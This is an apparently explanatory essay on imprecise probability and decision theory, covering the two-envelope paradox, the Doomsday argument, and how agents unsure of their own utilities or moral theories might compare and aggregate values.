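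Swapping only if she finds $20 is the gamble (0, −10, +20, 0), whose expected value ranges from −2 to +5.5. Adding a sure dollar to it gives (1, −9, 21, 1), which has an expected value of −1 when t = 0.2 and so is not desirable. Adding a sure dollar to the opposite gamble gives an expected value of −4.5 when t = 0.7, so that is not desirable either. This means neither the gamble nor its opposite is weakly desirable, so she isn't indifferent. Swapping only if she finds $10 is the gamble (+10, 0, 0, 0), which is desirable by partial gain, regardless of her credences.

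### Why she starts out indifferent

In the urn example, the evidence about blue and yellow was symmetrical, yet unanimity made bets on the two colours incomparable. This does not happen with the envelopes because every member of the set gives the player exactly an even chance of holding the smaller sum. Suppose instead that she distrusted the shuffle, and the members put this chance anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. If she knew that the envelopes held $10 and $20, the expected gain from swapping would run from −$2 to +$2. Exchanging the labels on the envelopes would still leave the set as a whole unchanged, but she would no longer be indifferent between keeping her envelope and swapping it.

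Gert de Cooman and Enrique Miranda distinguish the two kinds of symmetry in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008). A set of priors is weakly invariant if a transformation, such as exchanging the envelopes, leaves the set as a whole unchanged, and strongly invariant if it leaves each member unchanged. The difference disappears for an agent with a single prior, who has to give each envelope an even chance whether she watched a fair shuffle or has no idea how the host handed them out.

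So the player's initial indifference depends on her evidence that the pick was random, and a set of priors alone doesn't guarantee it. Blackwell's talk gave two imprecise solutions, and only the second, more complicated one made her indifferent. He wanted that result partly because of Ned Markosian's "simple solution" to the paradox. He thought Markosian's solution was incorrect but contained a compelling insight, that the player should be determinately indifferent about switching. At the time, Blackwell was not sure what evidence would best justify his second solution. The 2025 paper claims that its solution makes her indifferent and that the evidence supports it well.

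### What is still wrong with the switching argument

A set of priors alone does not give the explanation that Gill asks for. In the three-amount example, a player with a single prior can also see that swapping without looking inside the envelope gains nothing, and *The Relentless Two-Envelope Conundrum* reaches the same result with no prior over the amounts.

If the mistake is to let x stand for different amounts in 2x and x/2, using many priors will not correct it. Someone could calculate ½ × 2x + ½ × x/2 = 5x/4 under every prior in the set and conclude that they all favor swapping.

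A set of priors is more useful when x is one definite amount, such as the $20 the player finds. The doubtful step is then the claim that the other envelope is equally likely to hold half or double that amount. Restall and Priest (2008), in *Envelopes and Indifference*, trace the conflicting expected values partly to the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. A player who represents her ignorance with a set doesn't need that principle, so she doesn't have to claim that the chances are equal. But she could also reject the step without using a set, because no proper prior makes the chances equal at every amount.

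Blackwell's proposal is therefore more useful as an account of the opened envelope than as a diagnosis of the original argument. Even for the opened envelope, it implies only that a player who finds $20 doesn't have enough evidence to settle which envelope to take, which seems right for someone who knows so little about the host.

### Priors with infinite means

With three possible amounts, no coherent player would want to swap regardless of which amount she found. If a player did, the gambles "swap if I find $10", "swap if I find $20" and "swap if I find $40" would all be desirable to her. By combination, so would their sum, which is swapping without looking. The same reasoning about the amounts in the other envelope would make swapping back desirable. The two swaps add up to the zero gamble, so her set of desirable gambles would be incoherent.

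Combination covers only finite sums. If infinitely many amounts are possible, a player who would want to swap whichever amount she saw needs a further principle, conglomerability, to conclude that she should swap unseen. Roughly, this is the principle that an agent should want a gamble now if she would want it whichever of a list of possibilities she learned to be true. According to *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015), Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability is essentially Williams's theory with an extra axiom to account for conglomerability. So the two leading versions of the formalism differ over the kind of inference that the infinite switching argument uses. If gambles must be bounded, as in de Cooman and Quaeghebeur's definition, neither version applies directly to that argument, because the gain from an unseen swap has no upper limit when the amounts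 have none.

Like the other analyses that use precise credences, *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us* (Norton, 1998) rejects the inference when the means are infinite, because the sum of the expected gains does not converge.

A set of priors can't replace this reply. If every member were like Broome's prior, every member would favor swapping at every amount, and unanimity would bring the paradox back. To see what other members would change, suppose that each possible value of the smaller amount ($1, $2, $4 and so on) is q times as likely as the one before. When the player finds x, which is at least $2, the odds that she holds the smaller sum are q to 1, so the expected gain from swapping is

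(q × x − x/2)/(1 + q).

Under Broome's prior, q = 2/3 and swapping has an expected gain of x/10. Under a prior with q = 0.4, it has an expected loss of x/14. If the set contains both priors, swapping and keeping are incomparable at every amount above $1, as Blackwell's approach would suggest. But the player is no longer indifferent before she looks, because priors with q of 1/2 or more have infinite means, which makes the expected gain from swapping unseen undefined instead of zero. Limiting the set to values of q below 1/2 restores her indifference, but every prior in the set then favors keeping any amount above $1.

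A different set gives both results. It contains one prior for each possible ceiling on the smaller amount, with ceilings that start at $2 and double without end. Each prior spreads its probability evenly over $1, $2, $4 and so on up to its ceiling. Each has a finite mean, so they all give swapping before she looks an expected gain of zero. If she finds $8, the prior with a ceiling of $4 implies that she holds the larger sum and would lose $4 by swapping, while every prior with a higher ceiling gives swapping an expected gain of $2. Swapping and keeping are therefore incomparable, and the same happens at every amount above $2. She no longer has to invent a cut-off point, which was the problem with using a single prior to approximate complete ignorance.

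This set has to exclude Broome's prior, though, and the player was supposed to use every prior that fits her evidence. In practice she has a good reason to exclude it, since no host has unlimited money, but that reason doesn't apply in the idealized puzzle. If the host announced that she had filled the envelopes by Broome's method, only that prior would fit the evidence, and the player would need another reply to the paradox, such as Norton's.

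### Losing an opinion by looking

In the three-amount example, the player is indifferent until she finds $20, and then has no preference at all. Learning the amount leaves her with a less definite opinion, which may seem odd. Her credence in each pair ranged from 0.2 to 0.7 all along, but the disagreement about t affects the value of swapping only once she sees the $20.

In this example she is better off looking. The fault would be more serious if she were better off not looking. After opening the envelope she will swap $10 and keep $40, and she might do either with $20. If she swaps the $20, her expected gain is 10t, which ranges from $2 to $7 across her set of priors. If she keeps it, her expected gain is 5 − 5t, which ranges from $1.50 to $4. Without looking, her expected gain is zero, so looking is better under every prior in the set, whatever she does with the $20.

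The result is less comfortable if the host says only whether the envelope holds $20. If the answer is yes, the expected gain from swapping runs from −$4 to +$11, as before. If the answer is no, she holds $10 with probability 1 − t or $40 with probability t, so the expected gain is 10 − 30t, which runs from −$11 to +$4. Either answer leaves her undecided, an effect known as dilation. Suppose the host also offers her $1 to swap. Before hearing the answer, she should accept, because every member values the offer at exactly $1. After either answer, the members disagree about swapping even with the extra dollar, so unanimity allows her to keep her envelope. If she does, she gives up a dollar she was certain to want beforehand, so she might sensibly pay 50 cents not to hear the answer.

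A player with a precise credence would never pay to avoid free evidence, and many philosophers regard doing so as irrational. Bradley and Steele (2016) discuss this conflict between imprecise beliefs and the value of information in *Can free evidence be bad?*. At least in the example, the set of priors permits the loss but doesn't force it. The player could decide in advance to swap whatever the host says, and unanimity would allow her to follow that plan after either answer.

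### The Doomsday argument

Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, uses a set of priors against the Doomsday argument, which tries to predict how many humans will ever live from one person's place in the order of births. He concentrates on a version by the astrophysicist Richard Gott. Let r be the person's birth rank and N the total number of humans. If nothing is special about her place, the probability of having any particular rank, given N, is 1/N. Gott combines this with a prior proportional to 1/N, the same improper prior that seemed to express complete ignorance about the envelopes. Once she learns r, the probability density for N is r/N² from r upwards, so

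P(N is at most X) = 1 − r/X.

This reaches 95% at X = 20r. Someone who was the 100 billionth human could be 95% sure that no more than 2 trillion humans will ever be born.

Benétreau-Dupin objects that nobody should be able to learn so much from ignorance. Giving up the assumption that the person's place is typical does not help, because any other assumption about her place also leads to a prediction. He proposes replacing the single prior with a set of priors, each proportional to 1/N^γ for some γ above 1. (These priors are proper if N starts at 1, but not if N can be arbitrarily close to zero, as his formula allows.) He says that the 95% limit grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so the set as a whole yields no prediction.

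His own formulas do not support this. With these priors, the probability that N is at most X is 1 − (r/X)^γ, which reaches 95% at

X = r × 20^(1/γ).

The limit is about 4.5r when γ = 2 and about 15r when γ = 1.1, and it approaches 20r as γ approaches 1. Every prior in the set therefore leads to a probability of at least 95% that N is no more than 20r. In a set containing only these priors, all of them would support Gott's conclusion.

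Flatter priors repair the argument, and Benétreau-Dupin says that the set should include priors that decline arbitrarily slowly. Suppose that, for every possible M, the set contains a prior spread evenly from 0 to M. If M is above r, the 95% limit under that prior after learning r is r × (M/r)^0.95. That is about 700r if M is a thousand times r, and about 500,000r if M is a million times r. The limit has no upper bound across the set, so there is no number that N has a 95% probability of falling below under every prior.

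As with the envelopes, the outcome depends on which priors the set contains. A set of priors that all decline quickly gives Gott's prediction, and a set that includes very flat ones gives almost no prediction. With the wider set, the credence that N is at most 20r ranges from nearly 0 to 1 even after the person learns her rank. Benétreau-Dupin considers this a proper response to ignorance. Someone who thinks a birth rank is at least weak evidence about N will find this set too wide.

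Benétreau-Dupin treats predictions of the energy density of empty space similarly, and the decision rule matters there too. Steven Weinberg and his collaborators combined an even prior over the life-permitting values with the number of galaxies that would form at each value. Benétreau-Dupin replaces the even prior with a set of priors in which each value is favored by some members and not by others. To block the prediction completely, he prefers one hypothesis to another only if its lowest expectation is above the other's highest, a stricter test than unanimity. He concedes that this rule is probably too coarse for most inferences, but defends it here because physicists have no plausible alternative theory to compare the prediction with.

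## The same paradox for an agent unsure of its own utilities

An agent that is unsure what it wants can run into the same contradiction as the player with the envelopes, who knows that she wants money and is unsure only how much each envelope holds. Mennen (2013), in *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*, gives an example with three outcomes, A, B and C. The agent prefers C to B and B to A, but it doesn't know how strongly. It has a credence of 1/2 that getting C instead of A is worth twice as much to it as getting B instead of A, and a credence of 1/2 that it is worth ten times as much. The agent can have B for certain, or it can take a lottery, L, with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A.

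Let u1 be the utility function on which C is worth twice as much as B, and u2 the one on which it is worth ten times as much. A has utility 0 under both. The agent still has to choose units, and it could give either B or C a utility of 1:

| Units | Function | A | B | C | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B fixed at 1 | u1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| | u2 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| | average | 0 | **1** | 6 | **1.2** |
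| C fixed at 1 | u1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| | u2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| | average | 0 | **0.3** | 1 | **0.2** |

L is better by 1.2 to 1 with B fixed, but B is better by 0.3 to 0.2 with C fixed. Both halves of the table describe the same preferences, since the second half only divides u1 by 2 and u2 by 10.

L is better than B whenever C is worth more than five times as much as B. If we measure in units of B, C is worth either 2 or 10, which averages 6, so L comes out better. If we measure in units of C, B is worth either 0.5 or 0.1, which averages 0.3. That makes C worth only 3⅓ times as much as B, so L does not come out better. The ratio version of the switching argument has the same flaw, because it averages ratios whose unit differs between the two possibilities.

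Mennen came to the example from preference utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize the sum of everyone's utility functions. Adding up different people's functions requires a common unit. Someone who cares only about their own preferences faces the same problem if they are unsure what those preferences are, as does a machine that has to learn what to value.

### Two elephants and a human

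Brian Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering has a moral version of the problem with the same numbers as the envelopes. Two elephants and a human are about to feel pain, and someone can spare either the human or both elephants. She gives equal credence to two views. On one, all three count equally. On the other, each counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and an elephant has a quarter as many as a human. (Tomasik keeps this figure, from an outdated estimate, for the sake of the example.) Relative to helping the human, helping the elephants is worth 2 or 1/2, an average of 5/4. Relative to helping the elephants, helping the human is worth 1/2 or 2, again an average of 5/4, so whichever she plans to do, she seems to have a reason to switch.

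Uncertainty about a fact doesn't cause this problem. Suppose she values only the rate at which neurons fire in certain pleasure centers of the brain, and can create either one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute. The human's total is 1 in some unit, and she thinks the elephants' combined total is equally likely to be 1/2 or 2. The ratios are the same as before, but now the elephants' expected value is 1.25 and the human's value is 1, so she should create the elephants. Someone who used the elephants' happiness as the unit would favor the human, but she could show them the mistake by counting neural firings, just as the envelope player can count dollars. She has no similar quantity to count when she is unsure which of two utility functions is hers and they give elephants different weights.

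Tomasik warns against averaging moral weights. If a chicken matters either 2/3 or 1/10 as much as a human, with equal chances, the average is about 0.38. But on the same credences, a human is worth either 1.5 or 10 chickens. The average is then 5.75, which implies that a chicken matters about 0.17 as much as a human.

### Credence times scale factor

Suppose an agent has credences p₁, p₂, … in utility functions u₁, u₂, …, and multiplies each function by a scale factor, k₁, k₂, …, before averaging. The expected utility of an option X is then

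p₁k₁u₁(X) + p₂k₂u₂(X) + …

Adding constants to the functions still doesn't change the ranking. Each credence appears in the sum only multiplied by a scale factor. Multiplying all these products by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking either, so with two functions, the agent's choices depend only on the ratio of p₂k₂ to p₁k₁.

In Mennen's example, take the utilities with B fixed at 1, leave u1 as it is and multiply u2 by k. The two options are worth

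L: ½ × 0.4 + ½ × k × 2 = 0.2 + k

B: ½ × 1 + ½ × k × 1 = 0.5 + 0.5k

so L is better exactly when k is above 0.6. Fixing B at 1 under both functions amounts to setting k = 1. Fixing C at 1 divides u1 by 2 and u2 by 10, so k = 0.2. The two calculations fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

In the elephant example, let k be the scale factor of the brain-size view relative to the equal-weight view. Helping the elephants is better when k is below 2. The scale factor is 1 if the unit is the human's pain and 4 if the unit is the elephants' pain.

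Because only the product of credence and scale factor matters, nobody can tell from an agent's choices whether it has a low credence in a function or gives it a small scale factor. With k = 0.2 and equal credences, the agent chooses exactly as it would with k = 1 and a credence of 1/6 in u2. A bet on which function is correct wouldn't help, because the agent also has to value the winnings. Suppose it can choose between two offers, one that gives it B instead of A if u1 is correct and one that does so if u2 is correct. The first offer is worth p₁ and the second p₂k. If the agent prefers the first, it may think u1 is more probable, or k may just be small.

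Whether a life counts as good can even depend on the scale factor. Tomasik describes Jim, who has a happy childhood and then dies painfully of cancer at 23. A traditional utilitarian might give his happiness +10 and his suffering −1. A negative utilitarian, who gives suffering much more weight, thinks the suffering outweighed the happiness by ten to one. If both views give the happiness the same value, the negative utilitarian's numbers are +10 and −100, and with equal credence in each view, Jim's life averages −40.5. If they instead give the suffering the same value, the negative utilitarian's numbers are all divided by 100, becoming +0.1 and −1, and the average is about +4.

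### Equal ranges and equal variances

A normalization fixes the scale factors by applying one rule to every function. The simplest rule gives each function the same range, with 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. For A, B and C, this is the calculation with C fixed at 1, so k = 0.2 and B is better. In the elephant example, the range from all three individuals suffering to none suffering is 3 on the equal-weight view and 1.5 on the brain-size view. This makes k = 2, which is exactly the threshold, so the agent should be indifferent.

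Another rule gives every function the same variance, which is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord devote a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) to this method, which they call variance voting. The idea, as Gustafsson explains in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory* (2022), is that two theories with equal credence should have equal influence, meaning that both are equally far from a theory on which all options are equally good. Over A, B and C, the variance is 2/3 under u1 and about 20.2 under u2. The standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) are about 0.82 and 4.50, so k is about 0.18. B is better again, by 0.59 to 0.38.

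These answers depend on which outcomes the agent lists. Suppose it remembers that a disaster, D, is also possible in principle, with a utility of −20 under both functions (in the units where B is 1), though neither B nor L can lead to it. The ranges become 22 and 30, which raises k to 0.73. Equalizing the variances instead would raise k to 0.83. Both rules now favor L, though the agent has learned nothing about A, B or C.

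Mennen found a similar fault after trying the variance rule. Suppose one function assigns the outcomes X, Y and Z utilities of 0, 1 and 3, and another assigns them 0, 2 and 1. After normalization, Z has a total of 3.63, higher than Y's 3.25. If X then turns out to be impossible, normalizing again without it makes Y and Z tie, even though X was the worst outcome under both functions.

One response is to list only the options on offer. With only B and L listed, both rules give k = 0.6, so the agent is indifferent at equal credences and otherwise follows whichever function is more probable, however slightly. The same happens in every choice between two options on which two functions disagree, even if one function makes the difference between the options enormous and the other makes it trivial.

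At the other extreme, the agent could list everything possible. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total happiness, then has no best outcome and so no range. An unbounded function can still have a finite variance if the agent weights the possible options by probability. MacAskill and his co-authors suggest taking the weights from a fundamental prior, but Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on their past priors.

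Giving each view an equal range also favors views on which one person can change much of what matters. Tomasik considers someone unsure whether only his own welfare matters or that of all animals on Earth. He can probably raise his own welfare by a fair part of its range but can hardly change the total for all animals, so under this rule he should probably be selfish. Giving everyone an equal say makes sense for people, who can complain if others always outvote them. It is less clear why two hypotheses about what one agent wants should count equally, since more may be at stake if one of them is correct.

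### A shared reference outcome

Mennen's second suggestion is to hold fixed the values of the outcomes that the agent knows best. If the agent chooses between A and B all the time and has hardly thought about C, most of its uncertainty is probably about C. It should then give B the same value under both functions, so k = 1 and L is better. Mennen calls this promising but hard to formalize, and it doesn't help if B and C are both unfamiliar.

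In comparisons between species, human experience can serve as the familiar outcome. People know how bad their own pain feels, and a new estimate of the number of neurons in the human brain wouldn't change that. They don't know how much of the same thing happens in an elephant or a chicken. On this account, the uncertainty is about a fact, so the value of the human's pain should stay fixed, which favors helping the elephants. Using the chicken as the unit also makes the average infinite if there is any chance that chickens feel nothing, because a human might then matter infinitely more than a chicken.

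For someone who is sure that equal pain matters equally wherever it occurs, this is a good reason to fix the human's value. It doesn't apply to someone who knows how much the elephant feels but is unsure whether a small brain's pain should count for less. There is also more than one human experience that could serve as the reference. If a particular pain is equally likely to matter half as much or twice as much as a particular disappointment, each is worth 5/4 of the other on average, and the agent has to choose which one to hold fixed.

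### The value of an option, whichever function is correct

The philosopher Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 that an agent can maximize expected value without comparing theories. Aboodi (2022) explains in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* that Carr's agent spreads its credence over hypotheses about how valuable each option is, where an option's value is the value it has under whichever theory is correct. The envelope player can similarly treat the contents of the other envelope as an unknown number of dollars and calculate the expected number.

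But utility has no common unit like the dollar. In Mennen's example, C is worth either two or ten times as much as B, depending on which utility function is correct. To calculate the expected value of C, the agent also has to decide whether B has the same value in both cases, which means choosing k.

Aboodi accepts that the calculation works once the hypotheses share a unit, but asks what could justify an agent in believing that they do. He imagines a man called Extani*, who is unsure whether he may eat fish. Extani* reads on a blog that the philosopher Peter Singer recommends maximizing one function, then finds an old manuscript in which W. D. Ross recommends a different one. Although Extani* is thinking about functions rather than theories, he still has no reason to believe that the two share a unit.

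Aboodi's second character, Inti, does better. She has conflicting intuitions about fish and builds a hypothesis from each. If animal suffering hardly matters, eating the fish is worth +1 and avoiding it is worth −1, because she would miss a meal she craves. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, avoiding the fish is still worth −1, but eating it is worth −6. If she gives the two hypotheses equal credence, avoiding the fish has an expected value of −1 and eating it has an expected value of −2.5, so she should avoid it.

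Inti's answer depends on keeping the frustration of missing the meal at −1 under both hypotheses. If she multiplied the numbers in the second hypothesis by anything below 0.4, eating would be the better option. Aboodi thinks she can be justified in keeping the frustration fixed, because she constructed both hypotheses herself and all her evidence suggests that it would be equally bad under either. That is plausible, but the justification relies on using an outcome shared by both hypotheses as a reference point. Aboodi adds that the same justification would work equally well if Inti thought of her hypotheses as theories, which casts doubt on how much Carr's proposal gains by avoiding theories.

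### Uncertainty about the scale factor

An agent that doesn't know k might try treating it like any other unknown quantity. Suppose it thinks k is equally likely to be 0.2 or 2. If it keeps u1 fixed, the average scale factor of u2 is 1.1. That is above 0.6, so L has the higher expected utility, 1.3 compared with 1.05.

It could just as well keep u2 fixed and let the scale factor of u1 vary. That factor is 1/k, so it is either 5 or 0.5, with an average of 2.75. The options are then worth

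L: ½ × 2.75 × 0.4 + ½ × 2 = 1.55

B: ½ × 2.75 × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.875

and B is better. The agent used the same credences about k both times, so the original paradox has come back one level up. A further prior about which function to keep fixed would only repeat the problem.

The agent could avoid the conflict by using the geometric mean of the possible values of k. This is √(0.2 × 2), or about 0.63, and the geometric mean of 1/k is its reciprocal, so L is narrowly better whichever function the agent keeps fixed. However, the agent would need a reason to average k this way, and maximizing expected utility doesn't provide one.

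A prior over k covers only the ratio of the two scale factors, just as the switching argument used only the ratio of the two amounts. The agent could calculate an expectation if it had a prior over both factors on some universal scale of value. Gustafsson grants for the sake of argument that such a scale exists, but objects that the agent would have no evidence about where a theory lies on it. Two versions of utilitarianism could agree on every choice even though everything matters twice as much on the second. The standard arguments for utilitarianism support both versions equally, so any division of credence between them is arbitrary, yet the agent's choices under uncertainty depend on it.

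### Doing without comparisons

The agent could give up on finding k and follow the function it considers most probable. When applied to moral theories, this approach is called My Favourite Theory. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argued that it leads to consistent choices over time without comparing values between theories. Gustafsson later turned against the approach because of cases like the following.

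An agent has a credence of 1/2 in each of two moral theories, T1 and T2. It is about to read a new paper that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6. The paper is equally likely to favor either theory, and the choice that the agent faces afterwards depends on which one it favors:

| The paper favors | Option | Value if T1 is true | Value if T2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | up | 5 | 1 |
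| T1 | down | 4 | 4 |
| T2 | up | 1 | 5 |
| T2 | down | 4 | 4 |

An agent that follows its favorite theory will go up in both cases. If T1 is true, the paper has a 0.6 chance of favoring T1, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Going down in both cases is worth 4. The figures are the same if T2 is true. The agent therefore follows a plan that is worse according to both theories, and showing this doesn't require comparing the theories. More generally, if the paper raises the credence in the theory it favors to ½ + ε, the plan is worth 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4 for any ε below 1/4.

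Choosing the option most likely to be right has the same result. So does the Borda rule, which scores each option by the number of options a theory ranks below it minus the number ranked above it. Equal ranges and equal variances also fail if the agent recalculates them from the two options it faces. Gustafsson argues that any method without comparisons will do the same. Such a method can consider only that the theories disagree and that one is slightly more probable, so it is hard to see how it could recommend anything but the option favored by the more probable theory.

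Gustafsson also gives a longer version in which a separate chance event determines the stakes, and the agent still does worse on both theories (5.3 against 6 for the same change in credence). This version avoids making the stakes depend on which theory the paper favors, which may seem contrived.

An agent could avoid the bad plan by deciding what to do before it reads the paper and sticking to that decision. Neither theory would then permit the plan of going up in both cases. Gustafsson replies that this agent would ignore new moral evidence, and that the moment when it formed the plan is not special. The agent could instead normalize over all the plans available at the start. He objects that options the agent can no longer reach would then affect what it should do.

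Averaging with any constant scale factor also avoids the problem. Let k be the scale factor of T2 relative to T1. After a paper that favors T1, going up is better only if 0.6 × 1 > 0.4 × 3k, so k must be below 0.5. After a paper that favors T2, going up is better only if 0.6k > 0.4 × 3, so k must be above 2. No k meets both conditions, so the objection doesn't apply to an agent that normalizes once, over a fixed list such as A, B and C, and keeps the resulting k for every choice.

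Gustafsson concludes that averaging with an arbitrary but constant exchange rate may be the best approach to moral uncertainty, unless it is irrational to be uncertain between moral theories. This gives Mennen's agent a reason to use some k, but no reason to prefer 1 to 0.2. The agent could keep a set of scale factors, as it might keep a set of priors, or look for a compromise that doesn't use scale factors.

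### Bargaining

Tomasik prefers to think of his mind as a moral parliament, with factions that support different moral weights and bargain over how to use his resources. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant develop a similar idea into a decision rule in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They imagine each theory has a representative who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in the theory. The representatives can spend their shares separately or make a deal if both gain from it. The best deal maximizes the product of their gains, measured from what would happen if they failed to agree (the disagreement point). Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution.

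In one of their examples, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favors creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. She can give money to a fertility charity, a contraception charity or a charity that supplies malaria nets. If f, c and m are the fractions that she gives to each, the two theories value her donations at

10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

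If the representatives spend their halves separately, the fertility and contraception donations cancel out and the outcome has a value of 0 under both theories. If they agree to spend everything on malaria nets, the value is 3 under both theories and the product of the gains is 9, the highest possible. Multiplying the second theory's values by ten would multiply every product by ten, so the nets would still have the highest product. If Jane averaged the two theories' values instead, she would choose the nets only for scale factors between about 0.54 and 1.86. Outside that range, she would give everything to either the fertility charity or the contraception charity.

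For Mennen's agent, the result depends on the disagreement point. Suppose a fair coin decides between B and L if the representatives of u1 and u2 can't agree. With the utility of B fixed at 1, the coin toss is worth 0.7 under u1 and 1.5 under u2. Raising the chance of L makes the outcome worse under u1, and lowering it makes the outcome worse under u2, so the representatives can't agree on any change and the agent should toss the coin. Normalizing the utilities differently would give the same answers.

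Now suppose the agent gets A if the representatives can't agree. Both gain 1 from B, so the product of their gains is 1. They gain 0.4 and 2 from L, so the product is 0.8, and B is better. If the agent can mix the options, the best deal is a 1/3 chance of L and a 2/3 chance of B, with a product of about 1.07.

Bargaining therefore requires choosing a disagreement point instead of k. This is an improvement when it is obvious what would happen without a deal, as when Jane divides her money. It is harder to say what the disagreement point should be when the parties are two hypotheses about an agent's preferences.

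One might also ask why an agent should compromise between hypotheses when only one is correct. If the agent averages over the hypotheses, a coin toss between B and L can never be better than both. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that they find a good compromise between theories more attractive than a good gamble on which theory is true. Another advantage, in their view, is that bargaining prevents a theory with a tiny credence from determining every choice just because the stakes are enormous if it is true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) worked out a bargaining account in detail in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, but according to Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), they tentatively judged it inferior to the leading alternative in a 2019 draft.

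It is also unclear whether the representatives should bargain over each choice separately or over many at once. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this the problem of small worlds and regard it as the main challenge for bargaining approaches. Gustafsson's example shows why it matters. Suppose the representatives bargain only after the agent has read the paper, and a lottery weighted by credence decides if they can't agree. Again, no deal is possible, so the agent goes up with probability 0.6 in either case. On each theory, this plan has an expected value of 3.64, still less than the 4 from always going down.

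If the representatives bargain before the agent reads the paper, both prefer always going down to the lotteries, so they agree to do that. But the agent must then keep the agreement after the paper has raised the agent's credence in one theory to 0.6, and Gustafsson rejects this kind of commitment.

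## Keeping a set of scales instead of choosing one

Gustafsson's example gives Mennen's agent a reason to use a constant scale factor, but no reason to use 1 instead of 0.2. The agent could keep every k from 0.2 to 1 and prefer one option to another only when the first is better at every k. This applies the unanimity principle to scale factors instead of priors.

### An interval for k

Take the units in which B has a utility of 1 under both functions, and give each function a credence of 1/2. Dividing each product of credence and scale factor by their sum makes the weights add up to 1. The weight on u2 is then

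w = ½k / (½ + ½k) = k/(1 + k),

which runs from 1/6 to 1/2 as k runs from 0.2 to 1. B is worth 1 whatever w is. C is worth 2 + 8w, and L, with its 20% chance of C, is worth a fifth of that:

| k | w | Value of C | Value of L | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/6 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3/8 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 6 | 1.2 | 1 |

B is better at the bottom of the range and L is better at the top, so the two options are incomparable.

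An agent that was sure that k = 1 but had an imprecise credence in u2, ranging from 1/6 to 1/2, would have the same preferences. The interval for k is therefore equivalent to a credal set over the two utility functions.

The contradiction between the two scalings disappears because the agent no longer treats either as the correct one. Fixing B gives k = 1 and fixing C gives k = 0.2, and both values are now in the set. The choice of units doesn't matter, provided the agent converts the interval along with the utilities. Fixing C at 1 divides u1 by 2 and u2 by 10, so the same scale factors run from 1 to 5 in the new units. L is then worth 0.2 and B is worth anything from 0.17 to 0.3, so the options are still incomparable. If the agent kept the old interval of 0.2 to 1, it would have a different set, and B would be better than L for every scale factor in it.

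Averaging over k failed because the average of 1/k is not the reciprocal of the average of k. Intervals avoid this problem. For example, k lies between 0.2 and 1 exactly when 1/k lies between 1 and 5, so it makes no difference which function the agent keeps fixed.

The interval still settles many choices. Suppose the agent can choose between B and a lottery with some other chance of C, and A otherwise:

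| Scale factors in the set | B is better if the chance of C is | The lottery is better if the chance of C is |
|---|---|---|
| only k = 1 | below 16.7% | above 16.7% |
| only k = 0.2 | below 30% | above 30% |
| 0.2 to 1 | below 16.7% | above 30% |
| any positive k | 10% or less | 50% or more |

With the interval, raising L's chance of C from 20% to 21% leaves L incomparable to B.

In the last row, the agent does not compare the two functions at all. Unanimity then rules out an option only if some alternative is better under one function and at least as good under the other. A lottery with a 5% chance of C is worth 0.1 under u1 and 0.5 under u2, so this lottery loses to B, but L does not.

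Economists face the same problem when they add up the welfare of different people. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Amartya Sen (1970) observed that the literature had concentrated on two extremes, full comparability and none. His model lets the weights on different people's welfare lie anywhere within a range. We don't need exact weights to judge that Nero's pleasure at the burning of Rome did not outweigh the suffering of all the other Romans. The resulting order ranks more options than a rule that makes no comparisons between people, but fewer than a sum with fixed weights.

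### Admissible options and sets of pairs

Levi developed a general theory of choice under unresolved conflict in *Hard Choices* (1986). He rejects the prevailing assumption that an agent always has a single ranking that settles conflicts among its values. He thinks that people often have to choose before they have balanced their values, and that a rational act need only be admissible, not optimal. An option is V-admissible if it is best under at least one utility function in the agent's set. B and L are both V-admissible.

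Probabilities can be imprecise at the same time as utilities. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* explains that an option is then admissible under Levi's rule if it has the highest expected utility for at least one combination of a probability function from one set and a utility function from the other.

One can also start from preferences and derive the sets. A representation theorem shows that any preferences satisfying certain axioms correspond to certain probabilities and utilities. The classical theorems assume completeness and yield one probability function and one utility function. In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) replace completeness with the weaker axiom that strict preference is transitive and the agent never prefers an option to itself. They keep the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options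 with a third in the same proportions doesn't change which is better. With a modified continuity axiom and two axioms that keep the value of each prize nearly the same in every state of the world, they obtain a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution and a utility function.

The usual continuity axiom had to be changed to allow for agents who know very little about their own values. In one example with three prizes, the set contains every utility function that puts the middle prize strictly between the worst (0) and the best (1). The agent prefers the best prize to the middle one and the middle one to the worst, but the middle prize is incomparable to every lottery between the other two, even one with a 99.9% chance of the best prize. The usual axiom forbids this because it requires some such lottery to be better than the middle prize and another to be worse. The modified axiom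 constrains only preferences between options that are the limits of infinite sequences of other options.

A set of probability-utility pairs can also lack any compromise between its members. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider two people who differ in both their beliefs and their values but rank at least two prizes in the same order. They prove that no third pair of a probability distribution and a utility function preserves every strict preference the two people share.

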